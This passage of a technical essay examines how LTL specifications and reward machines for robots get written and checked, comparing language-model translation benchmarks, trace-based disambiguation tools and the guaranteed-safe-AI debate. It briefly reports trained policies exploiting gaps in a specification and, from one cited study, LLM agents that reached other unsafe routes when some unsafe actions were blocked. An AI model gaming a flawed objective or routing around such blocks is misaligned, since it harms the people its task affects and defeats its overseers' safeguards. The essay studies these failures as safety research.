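In a user study, people with almost no knowledge of LTL judged traces for sets of formulas written by respondents in the earlier surveys. The median number of judgements was 8 for three candidate formulas, 10 for seven and 13 for nine. One answer is enough to rule out a formula, so PICK collected more answers than the minimum, which may give some protection against slips. These medians measure effort and don't show how often people ended up with the right formula.

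PICK can only choose among the formulas it has. If the language model proposes only F(red ∧ X G ¬red), PICK has nothing to compare it with. PICK can therefore rewrite a formula to imitate a known misunderstanding, such as a missing G, and include the result as another candidate.

The LTL Tutor, the online tutor from the second section, uses the same rewriting to create wrong answers for its multiple-choice questions. For a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination, it starts from

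G(motor U (¬motor ∧ destination)).

Dropping the G gives a wrong option that catches learners who tend to forget it. Replacing ¬motor ∧ destination with *destination* gives one that catches learners who think U switches the motor off. When a learner picks a wrong option, the tutor explains the likely misunderstanding, shows a trace and chooses later questions accordingly. Prasad and colleagues assess learning by relating the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions answered, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. This can show whether people get better at the tutor's questions, but writing a formula from scratch is harder than choosing one.

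PICK's method of comparing two formulas at a time becomes laborious when there are hundreds of them. LTLTalk, an older tool that also works with pairs, can need n − 1 traces for n candidates. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, present a tool called ARTEMIS that asks fewer questions:

1. A language model splits the requirement into parts and writes several candidates for each part in restricted English, such as FRET's.
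2. The user confirms that the parts neither omit nor invent anything.
3. For each part, ARTEMIS looks for a trace that about half of the candidates accept, so that either answer eliminates about half of them.
4. When no trace can separate the remaining candidates for any part, ARTEMIS combines them into one formula.

In an autopilot requirement, for example, "exceeding sensor limits" could mean "upon limit", the first moment the limit is exceeded, or "whenever limit", every time it is exceeded. The choice is similar to the one between a state and a change in the third section. Another part of the same requirement had nine candidates, and three traces were enough to choose among them, while LTLTalk might have needed eight.

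Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements for ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems. The hardest requirement took 11 traces with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk, but on average LTLTalk used only about 1.7 times as many traces. The traces were short, averaging about three steps and three variables.

Software, rather than people, judged these traces using a formula that an expert had written, so the answers were always right. In practice, a single wrong answer would eliminate the right formula. If a person misjudged 5% of traces, independently of each other, the chance of judging 11 correctly would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. This risk of error makes PICK's extra questions look less wasteful.

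For 14% of the requirements, the language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025) produced no acceptable formula in 1,000 attempts. The researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates so that every search could succeed. A designer without those formulas would have had no correct candidate to find for these requirements.

With SynthTL, which Mendoza and colleagues presented in 2024, people check pieces of a formula instead of traces. The software splits a long requirement into a tree of short phrases, and a language model translates each phrase. A person accepts or corrects the pieces, and the software assembles them mechanically, so nobody has to read the full formula. One case study covered the controller in a bus protocol for computer chips, whose requirements had about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible translations. Reaching a correct specification required checking 96 pieces and correcting 18 formulas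 and 11 splits.

SynthTL also tests the finished formula against an existing hardware design, and a mismatch means one of the two is wrong. A designer training a new agent has no independent design to test the formula against.

Distinguishing traces also work for automata. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) describes a procedure that finds inputs on which a machine written by a language model behaves differently from a correct one, then asks the model to repair its machine. The procedure might never finish, because the model can keep proposing wrong machines. It also needs the correct machine in advance, which the designer of a new reward machine doesn't have, so a person would have to judge the traces.

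None of these tools can find a fault in the labelling function, because the user judges a sequence of names rather than what the sensors detect.

### Should a language model write the formula?

Three recent tests measured how well language models translate English requirements into LTL. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements from software documents five times. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) generated random formulas, turned them into English with fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results to produce 5,900 sentence-formula pairs.

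| Test | Published | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace requirements | December 2025 | GPT-4o | 44% |
| Software documents | August 2026 | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Software documents | August 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% |
| Software documents | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| Random formulas | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| Random formulas | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 67% |

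The tests differ too much to compare models across them. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so its score is mainly of historical interest.

GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of the 112 aerospace requirements. It found 98.5% of the propositions, so most of its mistakes were in how it combined them. Ma and colleagues then had the model describe each requirement as a tree of conditions and relations, and used fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. This raised accuracy to 88%. The 13 remaining errors came from ambiguous or incomplete requirements. In one case, the model translated "as soon as possible" with F, while the reference used X. Experts using a diagram of each tree corrected all 13 within ten minutes.

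Some of GPT-4o's supposed errors are debatable. One requirement covers a navigation system that is using two sensor modules. It must average their readings unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. With shortened names, GPT-4o wrote

G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average),

and the reference answer was

G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps))).

Because U requires its right-hand side to hold eventually, the reference is satisfied only if the system eventually switches to one module or regains GPS. In the trace {dual, average}, …, the system averages the readings correctly forever and GPS never returns. GPT-4o's formula accepts this trace, but the reference rejects it. Nothing in the English implies that GPS will return, so the reference contains the same mistake about "until" as the students' formulas described in the second section. The 49 may therefore understate how many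 of GPT-4o's formulas were reasonable.

Newcomb and Ochoa checked their 450 formulas by hand and accepted different readings of ambiguous sentences. About a quarter of the formulas were wrong. The most common problems were:

- leaving out part of the requirement (32 formulas)
- a badly formulated proposition (29)
- a formula that can be true when the requirement is violated (23)
- a missing temporal operator (18).

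Only two formulas had incorrect syntax. Syntax is still a serious obstacle in other specification languages, such as TLA+, which combines temporal logic with set theory. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports that at most 26.6% of the models' outputs were grammatical and 8.6% were correct.

The hardest of the 15 requirements looks simple. It permits a manual override except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO, and only 5 of the 30 attempts were right. GPT 5-mini, for example, wrote

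G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override),

where *auto* means that automatic mode selection is active. This requires the override to be available when neither condition applies, but it doesn't forbid the override when one does. The trace {auto, emcon, override}, … satisfies it. The formula is satisfiable, isn't valid and has no idle part, so the simple checks wouldn't help.

Several models made this mistake, so a second model is not a reliable check. If both models write the same wrong formula, no trace satisfies one formula and violates the other, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

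In the test with random formulas, accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and more deeply nested. These formulas had up to 80 symbols, and nobody had written them for a purpose, so their English paraphrases were often stranger than real requirements. Some paraphrases were also wrong. Bayat and colleagues reviewed those that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

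Their own pipeline relies on the user to catch errors. Fixed rules translate the model's formula back into English, and the software builds a controller only after the user approves the translation. For the "exactly once" mistake, the translation would be roughly "eventually red holds and, in the next step, always red does not hold". Few people would notice that this allows red to come on twice. A trace with two red steps makes the problem much easier to see.

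*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. Developers have released stronger models since those studies, so current error rates are probably lower. People aren't obviously better, since the specialists in the second section got about three in ten formulas wrong, though they worked from different sentences.

It therefore seems reasonable to let a language model write the first draft, as long as someone who knows the intent checks it. Prasad and colleagues argue that this person's work should be meaningful and moderate in amount. Judging about a dozen short traces fits that description better than approving a formula or an English paraphrase of it.

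Newcomb and Ochoa's results give a rough idea of how much this could help. GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time on a single attempt, and for 14 of the 15 requirements at least one of its five formulas was correct. A person judging distinguishing traces could have picked out the correct formula for those 14, but not for the other requirement, because all five formulas were wrong.

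## Does specification error undercut the safety case for explicit structure?

The checks in the previous section catch only some wrong specifications. A designer could respond by giving up on written objectives, or by keeping them and counting specification error as one risk among several. The choice depends on what a written objective contributes to safety and whether the alternatives avoid specification error.

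### The case for writing the objective down

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the office robot, a developer could argue that the specification is a short text that several people can inspect, and that it stays the same while training changes the policy. The developer would also argue that any behaviour that satisfies the specification is acceptable, and that tests or proofs show the policy satisfies it, so nobody has to understand the policy's neural network.

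*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes an ambitious version of this argument. It proposes that developers equip advanced AI systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper cites bridges as a precedent. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

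Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties, such as G ¬decoration, are at level 3. Level 6 is a comprehensive hand-written specification of safety, and level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every context. The office formula is easy to audit largely because it is at level 3 and leaves most of what people want unstated. Specifications at higher levels leave out less, but they are longer, so the author has more chances to make a mistake.

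### Harm with and without a violation

A run that causes harm either violates the specification or satisfies it. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ P(specification violated) + P(harm although satisfied).

The last term is the probability that a run both satisfies the specification and causes harm. The sum is an upper bound because some violations are harmless, such as the robot brushing against a plastic plant.

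If, for illustration, the risk of a violation is 0.001 and the risk of harm without one is 0.02, the bound on the risk of harm is their sum, 0.021. Training the robot until it never violates the specification lowers the bound to 0.020, while halving the risk of harm without a violation lowers it to 0.011.

The example favours work on the specification because violations are already rare. If a half-trained policy violated the specification in 20% of runs, the bound would be 0.22, and more training would be the obvious priority. So compliance is still useful, but specification error limits how much safety it can provide.

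Improving the specification can make the same policy look worse. Suppose that in 15 of every 1,000 runs the robot satisfies the formula but spills hot coffee on somebody. Those runs account for 0.015 of the 0.02 risk of harm without a violation. If the designer adds a label for such spills and the clause G ¬spill, the same policy violates the specification in 16 runs per 1,000 instead of one, and the risk of harm without a violation falls to 0.005. The bound is still 0.021, because the robot hasn't changed. But software can now count the spills, and training can reduce them. If training brings violations back down to 0.001, the bound falls to 0.006.

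The best argument for an explicit objective is probably that once somebody has noticed a harm and found a way to label it, the designer can have software measure it. This doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of.

The two risks also take different kinds of work to estimate. If a policy completes about 3,000 independent test runs without a violation, the designer can be 95% confident that it violates the specification in fewer than one run in 1,000, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Software can check those runs for violations. About 150 harmless runs are enough to show with the same confidence that fewer than 2% of runs cause harm, but a person who can recognise harm has to watch every run.

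Neither estimate holds if the robot later meets situations that the tests left out. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. That is one of their reasons for preferring proofs to tests.

A proof has a similar weakness, though, because it applies to a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.0001 and an errand of 200 steps, that bound is about 0.98, so a policy proven to comply perfectly in the model could still violate the specification in up to 2% of real runs.

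### Has the problem only moved?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly object to what the proof doesn't cover. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says of the framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing library and likes formal verification as one method among many, but would rather researchers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

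Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that software bugs would not make it fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. This resembles the risk split above, except that the remaining risk here comes from everything other than software, not just from wrong specifications. A cut of ten percentage points would still be well worth having.

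Dickson also argues that proving a virus's DNA harmless would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells. A commenter on the post objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something much narrower, namely DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

The main reply to the critics is *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), by one of the framework's proponents. Ammann concedes that the approach suits areas where the science is well understood, such as managing an electrical grid, and that it is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. On specifications, Ammann makes several points:

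- A safety specification can rule out certain states without describing everything that people want.
- Sometimes the verifier only has to show that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety.
- AI tools can look for surprising consequences of a draft specification.
- Most approaches to AI safety have a gap between intention and objective, but here many people can inspect the text.

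In a comment on that post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, explains the DNA proposal. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would refuse to make any others. "Make only what is on the list" is a small and exact specification, and a proof that the machine obeys it would be valuable. The proof would not show that the listed sequences are safe, which depends on the board. The formula is right, and any remaining error is in which sequences count as "permitted", much like an error in a robot's labelling function.

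A critic replied that advocates discuss closed, well-understood areas when arguing that the method is feasible, but current or near-future AI's need for rigorous guarantees when arguing that it is important. This is a fair complaint about the programme as a whole, but it has less force against a specification for a delivery robot, because the robot works in the kind of limited setting where Ammann expects the method to succeed.

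### What optimisation does to a gap

The figure of 0.02 for harm without a violation depends on the policy as well as the formula. Suppose 50 routes satisfy the office formula and one of them leaves a fire door open. A policy that picks among them at random leaves the door open in 2% of runs. If the harmful route is the quickest and training rewards speed, the trained policy will leave the door open every time. Both policies satisfy the formula in every run, so a designer who measured harm only early in training would get no warning of the increase.

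Dalrymple and colleagues accept this point. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system optimises strongly.

They also offer a partial remedy, which is to write specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the system has nothing more to gain. The office formula meets this condition when moves always succeed, because the probability of satisfying it can't exceed 1 and all 50 routes reach 1. Under a discounted reward machine, by contrast, a quicker delivery always earns more.

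Even without that pressure, something in the training process has to determine which route the policy takes. In Bacchiani's maze experiment, policies trained on a sparse reward mostly took the route that never triggered one of the clauses, although the other route earned the same reward. If the robot's wheels slip, the probability never reaches 1, so there is always a little more to gain.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a related difficulty with language-model agents that carry out transactions. In one study, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Forbidding particular actions may therefore do little to make a whole task safe, though this evidence comes from a single study.

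Another objection is that one wrong formula affects every robot that uses it. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a 2% chance of causing harm on a given day. If the accidents are independent, about 20 robots cause harm each day, and a day with more than 40 is extremely rare. Suppose instead that the harm comes from a gap in a shared formula that matters only during a power cut, and that power cuts happen on 2% of days. All 1,000 robots then fail together during a power cut. The average is the same, but the simultaneous failure is much harder to cope with, and ordinary testing could easily miss the gap.

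This objection also applies to neural networks. Copies of a network share their weights, so a mistake the network learned from human feedback would spread in the same way.

### Evidence from verified software

Software engineers have more experience than AI researchers with systems that provably meet their specifications. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three such systems, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps data consistent across several computers and comes with a computer-checked proof. The search found 16 bugs:

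| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface with unverified software | 11 | A server assumed that the network never loses a message |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool could report that any program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | One check was true whatever the program did |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in the verified systems. This is impressive, because protocols are notoriously hard to program and the team spent more than eight months on the search, looking specifically for such errors. They did find many protocol errors among the known bugs in mature unverified systems, so the proofs seem to have worked as intended.

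Jones (2017) objected to this comparison in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing list message about the study. Jones argued that because proofs take a lot of work, the fair question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources.

One of the two specification errors is especially relevant to learning agents. A network sometimes delivers the same request twice, and users of a system like IronFleet generally expect it to carry out the request only once. IronFleet's server ignored the duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property. They added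 a comment to the code to make this clear.

Leaving the feature out of the specification did no harm in IronFleet because the programmers knew what users needed and wrote it anyway. A learning agent would need to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the reward. If leaving out the feature saved a little time, training would tend to remove it.

Only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications. Neither caused the running servers to give wrong results, so testing the servers would not have exposed them, and the study may have missed others. The low count therefore doesn't show that such errors are a minor problem. The 11 interface bugs most resemble a robot's wrong labels and false assumptions about its environment. These figures count bugs in three research prototypes, so they don't measure how much harm each kind of error would cause.

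The study also gives some support to the worry that proofs encourage misplaced confidence. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so it reported success if the underlying prover crashed, even for a program that asserted a falsehood. A developer who believed the message would have been worse off than one with no verifier. This shows that confidence in a proof can be misplaced, though not that proofs make people careless about other precautions. In the reading experiments described earlier, people's confidence in their judgement of a specification was also a poor guide to whether they were right.

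### Testing and correcting a written objective

Defenders of explicit objectives can answer that a mistake in a written text is easier to find and fix than one spread across a network's weights. Fonseca and colleagues tried a method that supports this. Their software damages a working program at random and checks whether verification still succeeds. If the damaged program passes, the specification may be incomplete. Finding a change that disabled IronFleet's protection against repeated requests took an average of 18 attempts when they altered one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third.

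The same idea is much cheaper for a reward machine, because the designer can damage a trace instead of a program. Start with a good run:

∅, {coffee}, ∅, {office}.

Then replace the empty step after the pickup with a broken vase:

∅, {coffee}, {decoration}, {office}.

A reward machine for the coffee task that lacks the arrow from Carrying to Failed, like the one in the section on reward machines, gives the full reward for both traces. The designer can discover this in less than a second, before any training. A similar test could also expose a fault in a learned reward model, but the designer couldn't trace it to a missing arrow and would have to collect more data and hope that retraining fixed it. The test works only if someone has realised that decorations matter and given them a label.

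Once someone finds an error in the machine, one edit corrects it for every future robot. Littman and colleagues make a related argument for logical objectives. Designers often have to change numerical rewards when the environment changes, and may have to train an agent several times to find values that work. Littman and colleagues would like a task description to work in any environment, as a program works on any input. But a wrong description would then be wrong in every environment until someone notices and fixes it.

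Correcting a specification does not change a policy that has already been trained on it. The policy needs more training, unless the agent can follow many different formulas and can be given the new one. Some gaps between the specification and the intended objective also can't be closed within the same formalism. Subramani and colleagues found that LTL and reward machines can each express objectives that the other can't, so the designer may have to switch formalisms, which creates new opportunities for error.

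### Would learned memory avoid the error?

A reward machine both outputs the reward and serves as the agent's memory. A recurrent network can take over the memory by carrying information forward from step to step, and an attention-based network can do so by using earlier observations, but either one still needs a separate source of reward.

Suppose one agent uses the state of the faulty coffee automaton as its memory, and another uses a recurrent network but trains on rewards from the same automaton. Both earn the full reward for carrying coffee through a vase, so if that route is quicker, both have the same reason to learn it. Replacing the explicit memory with a learned one does not add the missing arrow to the automaton.

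The two agents differ in other ways. The recurrent agent doesn't need the machine's state after training, so it isn't exposed to the attacks Nodari studied, in which a faulty label puts the agent in the wrong state. It also might learn the bad route less well, but a designer can't count on that to protect the vases. However, its memory is a long list of numbers instead of one of four named states, which makes it harder to prove that the policy satisfies the specification. Learned memory may therefore make the risk of a violation harder to bound, and it doesn't change the gap in the specification.

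Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, tested a middle position between a hand-written reward machine and no explicit machine. Their software learned both the machine and the labels from observations and rewards. The agents had to reach some items on a map and avoid others, and observed either coordinates or images. They generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially when the task included items to avoid.

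Both kinds of agent received rewards from the same hand-written LTLf formulas. The experiment therefore compares ways of learning a task, and a mistake in a formula would have misled both. A learned machine can at least be inspected, but its symbols are unnamed, so a reader would first have to work out which of the five means "coffee".

This distinction matters for the argument about scale in *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, citing examples such as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His argument is a good reason to expect learned memory to overtake hand-designed memory in the long run, whatever the results on small maps.

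The success of learning at scale is a much weaker reason to stop writing down goals than to stop hand-coding strategies. Programs that taught themselves chess still got the definition of checkmate from people. That definition is the goal of chess, so it can't differ from what its author meant. Office work has no official rules that define its goals, so a written formula can be wrong, and more computing power helps an agent pursue a wrong formula as well as a right one. Scale could reduce specification error only if the agent learned the goal too.

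### Objectives learned from people

Learning an objective from demonstrations or human judgement avoids the error of a designer leaving a transition out of an automaton, but Dalrymple and colleagues list other problems. Most kinds of data fit more than one reward function, even in unlimited amounts. Many learning methods are also highly sensitive to their assumptions about how people produce the data, and the learned objective is usually a neural network that nobody can interpret.

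In the office gridworld, demonstrations can leave the objective ambiguous. If the shortest route to the office avoids every decoration, a person demonstrating the task will never touch one. No number of demonstrations on that map will show whether the person cared about the decorations or was just taking the shortest route. On a map with a vase in the way, the two explanations lead to different behaviour. The short clause G ¬decoration removes the ambiguity by requiring the agent never to touch a decoration.

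A learned objective can also have the wrong form. Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward-learning methods assume a Markovian reward. Such a model can't represent the coffee task, however much data it gets, unless the robot's observations show what the robot is carrying.

However, someone who watches the robot spill coffee will object even if the designer never created a label for spills, whereas a formula can't mention anything outside its list of propositions. Learned objectives have a different weakness, since they are unreliable in situations that the data didn't cover. It therefore makes sense to combine a short list of hard rules with people who watch a sample of the runs that satisfy them.

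Neither source helps when nobody has fully decided what the system should do, as with the canal lock's traffic lights in emergency mode. Writing a formula at least forced the engineers to ask the question. A learned reward model would have filled in some answer, probably without anyone noticing.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the difficulty of specification is not unique to their programme, because most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should optimise. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that dropping the formula removes the problem, but it doesn't show that a formula is the better choice. That depends on Jones's question about equal resources, which also applies here: given the same time and money, would a team cause less harm with a written objective or a learned one?

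### Planning with several formulas at once

A designer can also infer formulas from demonstrations, which gives a readable objective that nobody had to write by hand. Demonstrations usually fit several formulas, so Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, keep all the plausible candidates, each with a probability, and plan for the whole set.

Their main application is a robot that sets a dinner table. With names from the follow-up paper, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, a small example has these two candidates:

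φ₁ = G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), with probability 0.3

φ₂ = G ¬fork ∧ F bowl, with probability 0.7.

Both require the bowl and forbid the fork, but only φ₁ requires the plate to be there before the bowl. Every run that satisfies φ₁ therefore satisfies φ₂. (The follow-up paper states this the wrong way round, which shows how easily even specialists misread two short formulas.)

A run can satisfy one candidate and violate the other, so the planner needs a rule for scoring it. In Shah and colleagues' scheme, a satisfied formula counts as +1 and a violated one as −1, and there are four ways to combine the results:

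- **Most likely** uses only the most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage** adds up the results for all the formulas with equal weight.
- **Minimum regret** weights each result by the formula's probability.
- **Chance constrained** does the same, but keeps only the most probable formulas, stopping once their total probability reaches 1 − δ.

For the two candidates above, the scores are:

| Rule | Plate, then bowl | Bowl but no plate | Fork on the table |
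|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximum coverage | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimum regret | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Under maximum coverage and minimum regret, the robot puts the plate down first as a precaution, but it has no reason to under the other two rules. Software can compile the candidates and the scoring rule into a single reward machine that ordinary learning algorithms can use. In this example, the machine has five states.

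This protects against choosing the wrong candidate, but at the price of some unnecessary caution. As Shah and colleagues note, a robot that tries to satisfy many formulas at once may follow rules that nobody wanted. Their method of inference can strengthen such rules, because it favours the more restrictive of two formulas when a demonstration fits both. Each demonstration in which the teacher puts the plate down first doubles the odds of φ₁ relative to φ₂, since φ₁ has one more clause. After five of them, the probability of φ₁ has risen from 0.3 to

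(0.3 × 2⁵) / (0.3 × 2⁵ + 0.7) ≈ 0.93.

The teacher may just have had the plate closer to hand.

The follow-up paper addresses this by having the robot perform the run whose acceptability it is most uncertain about, then asking the teacher whether the run was acceptable. Here the robot could put down the bowl without the plate. If the teacher accepts this, that one answer outweighs the five demonstrations, and φ₁ is almost certainly wrong. In simulations, this method recovered the intended specification at least as well as learning from demonstrations alone. In a study where people taught a real robot to set a table, the average similarity between the learned and intended specifications was 0.86 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.92).

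The method assumes that the teacher's judgements and the labels are always correct. It also considers only formulas that combine three kinds of clause: things that must always hold, things that must eventually happen, and things that must happen in a certain order. If what the teacher wants doesn't fit that template, or involves something without a label, asking the teacher more questions won't produce the right formula.

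The weights can also cause trouble, because they reflect how likely each formula is, not how much harm violating it would do. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its owner wants coffee in the server room, and 5% sure that it must never go in there. Under minimum regret, going in scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and staying out scores −0.9, so the robot goes in. If breaking the rule would do 100 times as much damage as failing to deliver a coffee, the expected damage is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for going in and 0.95 for staying out. The robot should therefore stay out and ask, but it can only conclude this if somebody has told it how bad each mistake would be.
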